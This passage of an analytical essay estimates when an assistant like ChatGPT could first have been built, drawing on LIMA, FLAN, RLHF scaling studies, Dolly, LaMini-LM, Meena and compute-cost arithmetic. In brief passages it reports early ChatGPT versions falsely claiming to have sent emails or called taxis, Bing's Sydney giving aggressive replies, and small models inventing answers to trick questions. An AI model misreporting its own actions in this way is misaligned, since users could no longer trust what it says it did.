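This conclusion depends on what the judges rewarded. *LIMA* measured success mainly by preference, and people can prefer a well-presented answer even if it is wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on LIMA's examples with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On mathematics questions, GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-style answers more often, although many were wrong. LIMA's base model was also much stronger than anything available in 2018. By the rule of six, training it took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twice the figure for GPT-3.

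Builders might not even have needed 1,000 examples to start. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic made a base model behave like an assistant without any further training. They began each conversation with a 4,600-word text containing 14 invented exchanges between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. Two of the researchers had written the text without much planning. It contained no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the model often refused such requests anyway.

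The largest model in these experiments had 52 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $2.8 million on rented V100s in 2018. Builders using OpenAI's designs could not have copied the method directly, because the 14 conversations would not have fitted in the context window, which was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, compared with 8,192 for Anthropic's models. A shorter text with a single conversation also worked, though people seemed to like the results less.

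Askell and colleagues removed the need for the text with a method they call context distillation, which trains the model to give the same probabilities without the text as it originally gave with it. They suggest that this could also allow texts longer than a model can read at once. Little was lost, since people preferred the model with the full text only about 53% of the time. Both versions still invented facts, though, and InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons with a prompted GPT-3, which suggests that feedback adds a good deal to what a prompt can do.

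Schulman, however, told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even very good answers perfectly. A likely reason is that an expert's answer can include facts the model never learned, so training on it encourages the model to guess. His alternative was to have labellers edit the model's own answers over several rounds, so that they correct mistakes the model really makes, in text close to what it can already write.

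His experience with ChatGPT suggests how this can be true even if single behaviours take few examples. Early versions falsely wrote that they had sent an email or called a taxi for the user. Roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things fixed this, and the fix carried over to other abilities it lacked. That is about as few as LIMA's 30 dialogues. But the team had to see the false claims before it could write the examples, which a single round of training doesn't allow.

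The disagreement with *LIMA* is therefore mostly about how good the assistant has to be. *LIMA* reports that its model was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky choice of words could produce a weak answer. With a good base model, a prompt or 1,000 examples would have been enough for a basic assistant. For GPT-3.5 level, Schulman's repeated rounds are the safer assumption. Neither approach needed an algorithm from after 2017, and repeated editing didn't need reinforcement learning. With full hindsight, this stage would have taken builders in 2018 some months and some money, but they wouldn't have had to wait for a discovery.

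### Why conversation was the better format

InstructGPT's labellers had to handle whatever customers typed. Only 8% of the requests for which they ranked answers were chats, and in about one in six the customer wanted the model to continue a piece of text. A customer might enter the first sentence of a story about a wise frog, or several tweets labelled by mood followed by one with no label. The labeller had to work out what the customer wanted before judging the answers, and skip the request if it was too unclear.

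Schulman thought this vagueness had confused both the models and the labellers, and that the familiar idea of a helpful robot gave them a clearer target. He said the chat models developed a more coherent personality, behaved sensibly in a wider range of situations and were better at recognising their own limits. They could also ask what the user meant when a question was ambiguous.

OpenAI had come close to this idea with InstructGPT. For its final evaluations, it told labellers to settle doubtful cases by asking themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. But it hadn't made every request part of a conversation with such an assistant.

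The chat format needs no new technology. Builders could have marked where each speaker's turn begins and ends in the training text of any language model of 2018. Schulman said that another OpenAI model, trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" to it with a chat format added. That model wrote good prose and poetry but was less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and about what it couldn't do.

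## How large the underlying model has to be

Tuning can only turn a base model into an assistant if the base model is good enough to benefit from it. Google's first large experiment with instruction tuning suggested that a model needs tens of billions of parameters to benefit, more than any language model had before 2020. Later experiments got useful answers from models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but many of those models were developed with help from ChatGPT or similar models, which weren't available in 2018.

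### Where tuning made small models worse

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes the Google experiment, which produced a model called FLAN. The researchers took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and always tested the model on types they had left out of its training. A good score therefore meant that the model could follow a kind of instruction it had not been trained on.

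Their largest model had 137 billion parameters and was the base model of Google's LaMDA. Tuning raised its accuracy on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, from about 40% to 46%, where guessing would score 33%. In French-to-English translation, its score for similarity to human translations rose from 7.2 to 35.5 out of 100. But the untuned model scored 34.7 when the prompt included five sample translations, so it could already translate before tuning taught it to do so on request.

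Wei and colleagues then compared five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on new types of task but made the three smaller ones worse. The researchers suggest that learning the 40 or so training tasks may have used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

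This puts the threshold for their method somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues mention two other teams that succeeded with smaller models. One used instructions together with worked examples to improve a 140-million-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks, and the other used a model with 11 billion parameters. Their choice of tests may also have hidden some of the benefit of tuning. One of the three task types in the size comparison was commonsense reasoning, which often means finishing a sentence or paragraph, something a base model already does. Even the 137-billion-parameter model beat its untuned version on only three of seven such tasks.

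Anthropic found a lower threshold when it used human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) covers seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Hired workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at every turn. After training on these choices (RLHF), the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models on most tests of knowledge and reasoning when they had to answer without examples, while the smaller models lost accuracy. The pattern was the same for writing Python code, although the team left out the 3-billion-parameter model because they could not train it stably.

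If Anthropic trained all seven models on the 400 billion tokens it used for the largest, the change from loss to gain came between 7 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the 3.14 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. Even this threshold may be too high, because the reward model was trained almost entirely on feedback about replies by the 52-billion-parameter model, and the text it had to score from small models was quite different. Bai and colleagues also warn that their multiple-choice format, which lists the possible answers, tends to help large models and hurt small ones. This can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump.

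RLHF lowered the small models' test scores, but the workers liked talking to them more afterward. These included some models more than fifty times smaller than the largest, with about a billion parameters or fewer. Askell and colleagues had found a few months earlier that simple interventions, such as a prompt, help large models more than small ones. But Ouyang and colleagues found that, on requests from OpenAI's customers, human feedback improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. Their smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters.

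The case for a high threshold is based mainly on new academic tasks and test scores. These results are strong evidence that tuning won't make a small model generally capable, but much weaker evidence that a small model can't become a basic assistant.

### Assistants from older models

In March 2023 the software company Databricks tried to make an assistant, called Dolly, out of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in June 2021. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained the model for 30 minutes on one machine, using about 50,000 requests and answers from a Stanford collection called Alpaca.

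The change in behaviour was obvious. When the user requested a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced remarks about Poe by two invented speakers, while Dolly wrote a letter. Asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J wrote a confession about procrastination, while Dolly gave a numbered list. The list included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice, and *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy. Other answers also had the correct form but unreliable content. Dolly correctly classified quantum entanglement as a "scientific concept" and a camera as a "product", but it also classified the gene-editing method CRISPR as a product.

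Tuning hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests. Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card* gives results for seven of them, which average 58.5% for GPT-J and 59.4% for Dolly. A version trained on the examples ten times over averaged 60.1%. The company also lists programming, mathematics, dates and factual accuracy among Dolly's weaknesses.

Conover and colleagues conclude that following instructions doesn't seem to require the latest or largest models. Their examples support this, even though their company chose them to promote a service it sells. But they go too far in suggesting that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT may come from the tuning examples rather than from larger or better base models. Dolly had learned how an answer should look, but it still couldn't write reliable code, which is part of the definition of GPT-3.5 level.

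GPT-2 is an even better test, because it existed in 2019. *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) tuned it at three sizes, along with many other models. The main collection paired 2.58 million requests with answers by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that ran ChatGPT in early 2023. To compare sources of training data, the researchers also tuned each model on samples of 52,000 examples from several collections. Two of these, P3 and FLAN, consist of older academic datasets rewritten as instructions, with no answers by ChatGPT. The table shows average scores on 15 language tests.

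| GPT-2 version | Before tuning | Alpaca | P3 | FLAN | Sample of the ChatGPT-written collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 47.4 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 |
| 774 million | 51.4 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 55.0 |

The academic examples raised the largest GPT-2's score by more than four points and the smallest's by two at most. Wei and colleagues saw tuning harm a model with 8 billion parameters, but they kept the tested types of task out of training, whereas Wu and colleagues drew on collections that cover many of the same tasks as their tests. For example, the original FLAN datasets include HellaSwag, which is one of the 15 tests. GPT-2 may have improved just because it had trained on the tested tasks. These scores therefore show that a small model can learn many tasks at once, but not that it follows unfamiliar instructions.

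Wu and colleagues had eight people grade answers to 114 everyday requests. Larger models generally did better, and examples in the style of Alpaca helped more than the academic ones, though the academic ones had helped more on the tests. All the tuned models remained far behind gpt-3.5-turbo. The graders found them poor at code, mathematics and logical reasoning, and Wu and colleagues had not designed them for multi-turn conversations.

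### Parameters, computation or recipe

A small experiment in the same project helps separate the effect of the base model from that of the tuning. Wu and colleagues wrote 40 questions that a good assistant should decline to answer directly, because they concern events that never happened, the distant future, nonsense or very obscure facts. They counted how often each model made something up. All the models in this table were tuned on the same ChatGPT-written collection, although GPT-J and LLaMA went through it half as many times as GPT-2 did.

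| Base model | Parameters | Approximate training computation (FLOP) | Failures out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 40 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 5 × 10²⁰ | 38 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 10²¹ | 35 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 26 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 12 |

The computation for the two smaller versions of GPT-2 assumes that OpenAI trained them on as much text as the largest. For comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo failed once.

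GPT-J and LLaMA have almost the same number of parameters, but LLaMA failed less than half as often. Meta had trained it on two and a half times as much text, and probably better text. How good an assistant a model can become clearly depends on more than its number of parameters. Examples of the right behaviour evidently matter too, since Alpaca-7B, which Stanford built on the same LLaMA model with its own collection of examples, failed all 40 questions. A weak base model evidently benefits less from such examples.

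Databricks' scores give another reason not to rely on parameter counts. A model by the chip company Cerebras averages only 55.0% on the seven tests, less than GPT-J, even though it has 13 billion parameters, more than twice as many. Cerebras used about 20 tokens per parameter, so training took around 2 × 10²² FLOP, also somewhat more than GPT-J. The recipe is therefore the likely cause of the lower score. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern at smaller sizes, where GPT-2 beat Cerebras models of comparable size both before and after tuning.

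The type of network matters too. Some of the best small models in *LaMini-LM* have two parts, an encoder that reads the whole request and a decoder that writes the answer. One with only 248 million parameters matched the untuned LLaMA-7B on the 15 tests. It started from Flan-T5, which Google had already tuned on a large set of instructions. The untuned Flan-T5 models did well on academic tests but struggled with everyday requests, so here too a test score overstates how useful a small model would be as an assistant.

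Most of today's small chat models are small only in their number of parameters, so they are weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, which easily beat the chat models trained on dated text, has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than GPT-J and about 24 times as much as GPT-2. Alibaba trained the later Qwen3-4B on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times as much as GPT-3. Such a model takes little compute to run, and a builder could have stored it on a single chip of 2018. But training it then would have cost more than training GPT-3, and no one had 36 trillion tokens of suitable text.

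A long training run can therefore make up for a small number of parameters, as long as there is enough good text. Training computation is a better measure of size than parameter count for estimating when the first assistant could have been built, though a poor training method can waste much of that computation.

### Without help from later models

Dolly and the LaMini models were both trained on data that an earlier builder would not have had. DaVinci003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, generated the Alpaca examples used to train Dolly, and ChatGPT wrote the answers for LaMini. Current small models often learn from larger ones too. For instance, Alibaba used the outputs of its larger Qwen3 models to train Qwen3-4B.

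How much this matters depends on what the small model gets from its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copy its style much more than its abilities. Human raters were at first impressed by the confident, well-organised answers, but more careful tests showed that the imitators had gained little on tasks their training examples didn't cover. Using a better base model helped more than training on more imitation data.

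This finding is usually cited against small models, because a fluent answer can hide a lack of knowledge. It is partly good news for builders in 2018, because if the teacher model contributes mostly style, the knowledge in Dolly's answers came from GPT-J, and people could have supplied the style. Dolly's test scores are consistent with this, since training on 50,000 examples from a much stronger model changed the average by about one point.

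Without a teacher, a team mainly loses cheap labour. At the rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's labellers, ten minutes per answer and $20 an hour, 52,000 answers would take 8,700 hours and cost about $173,000. A start-up could afford that. The 2.58 million answers in the LaMini collection would cost $8.6 million at the same rates. They average only 33 tokens, so people might write them several times faster, but a small team still couldn't have paid for them all and would have had to make do with a small fraction.

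There is good evidence that a fraction would have been enough. In April 2023 Databricks released Dolly 2.0, which it had tuned on about 15,000 examples written by its employees. At the rates above, those examples would cost $50,000. People also provided the feedback for Anthropic's models and nearly all of it for InstructGPT. *LIMA*'s 65-billion-parameter base model needed only about 1,000 examples, but it contained far more knowledge. Nobody has shown that so few would be enough for a model like GPT-J.

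Some of the behaviour that a model learns from a teacher would be harder to produce without one. LLaMA learned to reject most of the trick questions when it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but it answered all of them when it was trained on the Alpaca examples. People could have written examples of polite refusal in 2018, but they would first have had to notice that the model needed them. Schulman's team noticed this when early versions of ChatGPT falsely reported having sent emails.

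The base models themselves did not learn from a stronger model. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text before any capable language model existed, and EleutherAI trained GPT-J on a collection of text from 2020. With human-written examples in place of the imitation data, a model of a few billion parameters recognises a request and answers in the right form but often gets the facts wrong, which fits the definition of a basic assistant.

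### Were the early chatbots too weak?

If such small models can follow requests, it seems odd that earlier chatbots had so little success. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both had long experience of the field, disagreed about the reason in early 2023. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. They were debating whether research on RLHF had dangerously accelerated AI, which depended on what had made ChatGPT work.

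Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. Habryka answered in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so most of ChatGPT's success was due to it. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

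Habryka doubted this. He argued that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the model makes controversial statements, which he said had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that the biggest problem was that the underlying models were "way way weaker than GPT-3.5".

One of Christiano's experiences supports his view. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, built a prototype that applied human feedback to an LSTM, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. The feedback method had just worked for game-playing agents and simulated robots, so the weak language model is a plausible reason for the failure, although a single abandoned prototype can't prove it.

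Google's chatbots are less clear evidence. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, but its training took between 9 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, not far below GPT-3's. By the rule of six, that is enough for 6 to 12 trillion tokens. Google can't have had that much conversation to train on, so it must have repeated its text many times, and much of the computation probably improved the model little. LaMDA is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. With 137 billion parameters, it was nearly as large as GPT-3, and after instruction tuning its base model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. LaMDA may still have been weaker than GPT-3.5, but it was strong enough for a basic assistant. It lacked training to do what users wanted, which need not have been RLHF.

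A few weeks later Habryka found an apparent test case. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon became known for aggressive replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had done the ordinary tuning badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and neither LaMDA nor an OpenAI model tuned without RLHF had that problem. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, so its base model was not too weak.

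Habryka's argument is therefore strongest for a product that a large company can offer to millions of strangers, some of whom will try to make it misbehave. The evidence on the abilities themselves favours Christiano. With tuning held constant, failures on the trick questions fell from 35 to 12 as the base model improved from GPT-2 to LLaMA, and nobody made a model of GPT-2's quality useful for programming by tuning it. Both targets here are defined by what the assistant can do, so the minimum size depends on how capable the base model has to be.

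### The size each target needs

GPT-2 is just about too small for a basic assistant. Even when trained on millions of ChatGPT's answers, its largest version made up a reply to almost every trick question, and nanochat, at a similar level, is barely usable. The smallest InstructGPT is a more convincing lower limit. It had 1.3 billion parameters and, if OpenAI trained it on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-J, at 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, is a safer choice because Dolly shows directly what such a model can do after light tuning. Training GPT-J on rented chips in 2018 would have cost about $320,000. These figures are for the training methods of 2020 and 2021. The best later model design might cut them to between a quarter and a third of their size, even without better training text.

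No experiment has shown that a model in this range can reach GPT-3.5 level with the text available in 2018. LLaMA-7B took three times as much computation as GPT-J and was trained on 2.58 million of ChatGPT's answers, but it still performed well below ChatGPT. A speculative estimate puts GPT-3.5's training at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and later recipes reduce the computation needed by a factor of 6 to 36. The best estimate is therefore 7 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to a model with roughly 25 billion to 60 billion parameters.

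| Target | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant, recipes of 2020–2021 | 1.3 billion to 6 billion | 2 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²² |
| GPT-3.5 level, full hindsight | 25 billion to 60 billion | 7 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ |

*LIMA* suggests that the second row is about right. Training its base model took slightly more computation than the top of the range, and people usually judged its answers at least as good as DaVinci003's. But such preferences are weak evidence of skill with code, so the upper half of the range is the more cautious assumption. A builder could have trained a smaller model for longer, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-4B, but that would have required more text and probably more computation.

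## Why nobody built it sooner

By 2018, a well-funded company with full hindsight could have bought the chips, collected the text and hired the labellers. Nobody had that hindsight, so the earliest realistic date also depends on when people learned that such a system would work and be worth the money.

### An investment nobody could justify

Dynomight asks why nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005, when BlueGene/L was already fast enough. One obvious answer is that the transformer and many other methods did not exist yet. Another is that the laboratory with the machine cared about nuclear weapons, not AI. Dynomight accepts both answers but thinks they leave open why nobody had invented the methods and why nobody was building supercomputers for language models.

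Dynomight's explanation is a feedback loop. Twenty years ago language models existed but weren't very good. As computing became cheaper, researchers could try models that needed more of it. Promising results attracted more people, whose ideas led to better models, and those models attracted money for still more computing. Cheaper chips therefore lowered the price of building a system and also sped up the search for what to build.

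In 2000, language researchers did not know how to improve their models much, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. Nobody could have justified a single huge investment on that basis, so the field moved in small steps. By contrast, when the United States committed to a moon landing in 1961, engineers understood the physics and everybody knew what success would look like.

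Dynomight concludes that a demonstration gives away more than the technical details do. The ancient Romans had no reason to explore the Atlantic, but they might have learned to build ocean-going ships if they had found a chest of gold labeled as coming from an island there. Similarly, a company that shows what its system can do tells its rivals that the investment will pay off.

OpenAI's early history fits this account. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman describes how OpenAI began as a research laboratory with no plan for a product. It trained programs to play video games, and its founders didn't realise how expensive the computers would become. In 2019, the year it announced GPT-2, the company had evidence that larger models would be better, so it created a for-profit arm and raised money from Microsoft. GPT-3 followed a year later.

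### What researchers could predict in 2017

Dynomight thinks the uncertainty began to lift around 2018. One important measurement was public slightly earlier, in December 2017. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, describe experiments at the Chinese technology company Baidu on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger amounts of data and found that, in every field, the error followed a curve of the form

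error = α × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls.

For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, with almost the same value for LSTMs and a rather different recurrent network. On this curve, ten times as much text lowers the prediction penalty by 14%. The best model size also grew predictably, about fivefold for the same tenfold increase in text, so that 14% improvement takes roughly 50 times as much computation. Halving the penalty would take almost 40,000 times as much text, compared with about seven times as many pictures for image recognition.

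This partly answered Dynomight's list of unknowns. Researchers now had a dependable way to improve language models and could estimate how much data and computing time it would take, but the estimates looked discouraging. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need far more data to become much more accurate, and that some training runs would take months or years on existing machines. They stressed the importance of more computing power, but also hoped that someone would find a way to make accuracy improve faster as data increased.

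They had also measured only errors. They could use their curve to predict the error of a much larger language model, but not whether it could translate, summarise or write a program on request, which an investor would have needed to know.

Schulman's change of mind suggests that this was what had been missing. He told Patel that he was already "pretty bought into scaling" when OpenAI finished GPT-2, but he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much computation. Believing that larger models would be better was evidently not enough to make him drop his other work. This is one man's recollection five years later, but he had better information than almost anyone outside the company, so others had even less reason to be convinced.

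### Meena had the computing power but another goal

Google's chatbot Meena is close to a natural experiment on whether enough computation was sufficient. By January 2020, Google had trained Meena with roughly 30% to 60% as much computation as GPT-3 would take. That is within the range estimated above for reaching GPT-3.5's level with full hindsight, but Meena was far less capable than ChatGPT.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. The model learned to predict each reply from up to seven earlier messages, and went through the whole collection 164 times.

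To test Meena, they had people chat with it about anything and judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. The score is the average of the two percentages. If the score counted only whether replies made sense, a chatbot could do well by being vague. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. Meena scored 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%, and two established chatbots, Cleverbot and Mitsuku, each scored 56%.

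Meena could be entertaining to talk to. When a user mentioned that cows are smart, it replied that one had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", and that horses go to "Hayvard". It recommended *The Grand Budapest Hotel* to another user and correctly named the director. The researchers picked these conversations as good examples, but also printed bad ones. In one, Meena answered a question about Paris sensibly and then kept repeating that it would love to go to Japan, whatever the user wrote. About a third of conversations with the basic version had some repetition toward the end, before the team added a rule to block it. Meena also imitated the people it had learned from, for example by telling one user that it had heard a joke at the mall.

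It had more basic limits as an assistant. It could read only 128 tokens of conversation at a time, so it could not have summarised a page of text. The team had removed messages that contained links, were longer than 128 tokens or were less than 70% letters, which must have excluded a lot of code and arithmetic. Its main set of test conversations did not include factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs, or sums, such as 1 + 1.

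With a different goal, Google could probably have had a basic assistant in early 2020 by spending the computation it used for Meena on a larger model and more varied text. The model that Anthropic prompted to act as a general assistant in 2021 had taken about as much computation as Meena. Google's larger model would have been too big for one chip, but in November 2018 Google researchers had published a way to divide models among chips. OpenAI had also shown by September 2019 that human feedback worked on GPT-2. The comparison with Anthropic somewhat overstates what Google could have done, because Anthropic had the software of 2021 and had seen GPT-3.

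Google's choice was defensible. Other chatbots relied on handwritten rules and collections of stored replies, and Adiwardana and colleagues showed that a single large network could do better. They also found that the versions of Meena that were best at predicting text got the best ratings from people, with prediction accounting for 93% of the differences in score. Such a link between the penalty and a visible ability had been missing in 2017. But the ability was human-like conversation, so the result was a reason to build a better chatbot. The best evidence that a general text predictor could do many other tasks came four months later, with GPT-3.

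### The 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI published that evidence in May 2020 and released ChatGPT 30 months later. The company may have had the evidence for longer. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it had finished training GPT-3 about seven months before the paper appeared and could have published about four months sooner.

Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it offered GPT-3 to outside developers, but thought the model wasn't good enough. GPT-3 then sold only moderately well, and the only kind of business customers managed to build on it was writing advertising copy. OpenAI noticed, however, that developers were using its web page for testing the model to chat. The company saw this as a sign of demand, and by then it was also getting better at RLHF.

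GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. Schulman's team spent most of that year on the chat version and let friends and family try it. When GPT-4 finished training in August, OpenAI planned to launch the chatbot with the new model. The staff had become used to GPT-4 and no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, so many feared that nobody would care about a chatbot that used it. Altman was among a minority who worried instead that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would be too much of a shock. He decided to release the interface first, with GPT-3.5, as a "research preview".

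Altman expected the preview to do well, but he called its success "a shock". OpenAI had been thinking of releasing GPT-4 in January 2023 but didn't release it until March. If the majority had prevailed, ChatGPT would probably have come out several months later.

Hardly any of the delay in building a basic assistant was technical. GPT-3 was larger than Anthropic's prompted model, and by early 2021 OpenAI was testing a version of GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations. OpenAI could have put a chat interface on that version almost two years before ChatGPT. Altman may still have been right that the model was too weak for a good product, since even the finished InstructGPT often made things up.

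OpenAI spent most of the first 20 months getting a better base model for a chatbot at the GPT-3.5 level, although it might have started the training run sooner if it had been sure of the payoff. The last ten months look more avoidable. By January 2022 the company had the labelled data behind InstructGPT and a working procedure for using it. A team certain that the public wanted a chatbot could perhaps have adapted these to GPT-3.5 in three or four months and released the product about half a year earlier. Schulman's team did use some of the extra time to make the model more honest about what it could not do, which improved the product.

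### What a demonstration is worth

If demonstrations matter as much as Dynomight thinks, GPT-3 should have sped up other laboratories. Cottier tried to estimate by how much in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and computing power to build such a model, but held back because they did not realise how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. DeepMind finished training a larger and better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

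Cottier's estimate is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He began by asking how much later an informed observer would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and combined three answers:

- The average trend in training computation pointed to a date 25 months later. He gave this a weight of 30%, since the largest models are usually well above the average.
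- Allowing for a model that uses ten times as much computation as the trend, which was fairly common, reduced the gap to 2 months. This got a weight of 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

Cottier then lowered the figure to six months because interest in language models had been growing since 2018, and because a former Google engineer told him GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said colleagues had started to scale up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

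The result is an informed guess. Half the weight is on a figure he read off a chart by eye, and he used his judgement to cut the final estimate from eleven months to six. It also applies only to two rich companies that were already working on language models in 2020. A hint in 2015 might have saved them years, because almost nobody was moving in that direction yet.

Cottier's other findings partly support Dynomight. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up similar projects. The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak for about six weeks after the paper's release, then rose sharply in July 2020, when early users posted examples of it writing working code. People responded more to a demonstration they could understand than to tables of test scores.

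Seeing GPT-3 demonstrated was not enough for organisations with less money to replicate it. Meta published the first successful replication in May 2022, almost two years after the original. EleutherAI had also tried, but could not get enough chips. Cottier found that every known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. The details also helped more than Dynomight acknowledges, since several of these projects relied on free software that Nvidia had released for training large models.

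### Whether the knowledge needed chips too

One objection to treating knowledge as a separate ingredient is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need computing power. If each discovery had to wait for the chips needed to test it, better foresight could not have led to a system like ChatGPT much sooner.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation such experiments took. He listed 36 new methods that went into two recent models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. These are some of the methods from the years that matter here:

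| Method | Published | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tensor parallelism, which divides each layer of a model among chips | 2019 | 7 × 10²² |
| DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and text | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |

The early methods took very little computing power. Google's researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight P100 chips. The same experiments would have cost about $900 on rented V100s in 2018. BlueGene/L could have run them in less than a week in 2005, and they would have taken around seven weeks on eight of Titan's chips in 2012. So a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why nobody found the transformer five years sooner.

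Barnett studied whether legal limits on computing power would slow research, and his overall result also weakens the objection. About half of the 36 methods needed no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The computation used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, but the computation a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold a year. Researchers were therefore spending more on their experiments over time, and some might have managed with less.

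However, his figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each method built on, and later work to check that it still worked in larger models. Those omissions matter most for the transformer. Its inventors could start from years of work on attention and translation, much of which had depended on graphics chips. Someone trying to invent it in 2005 would have had to test many other ideas, and would have been very unlikely to get a week on the world's fastest computer for each test.

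The objection is much stronger for knowledge about scale. Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of chip time to measure their curves. DeepMind's experiments on model size and text took a third as much computation as GPT-3. GPT-3 itself was the evidence that changed Schulman's mind. Nobody could have replaced that experiment by thinking harder, because no theory predicted which abilities would appear at that size.

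Training a model as large as GPT-3 became practical for a large laboratory around 2018. If Cottier's guess is right, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in late 2019, so it became convinced that such a model was worth training at most a year or two after anyone could have had good reason to think so.

A company like Google would have avoided even that delay if someone had convinced it in early 2018 that a useful assistant was possible and would cost several million dollars to train. It would still have had to clean the text, divide the model among its chips and learn how to manage labellers. By the same guess, OpenAI took about a year and a half to get from GPT-1 to a finished GPT-3, without being sure the effort would pay off. With another six months for labelling and tuning, the company could have had a basic assistant by about early 2020, when Google was presenting Meena.

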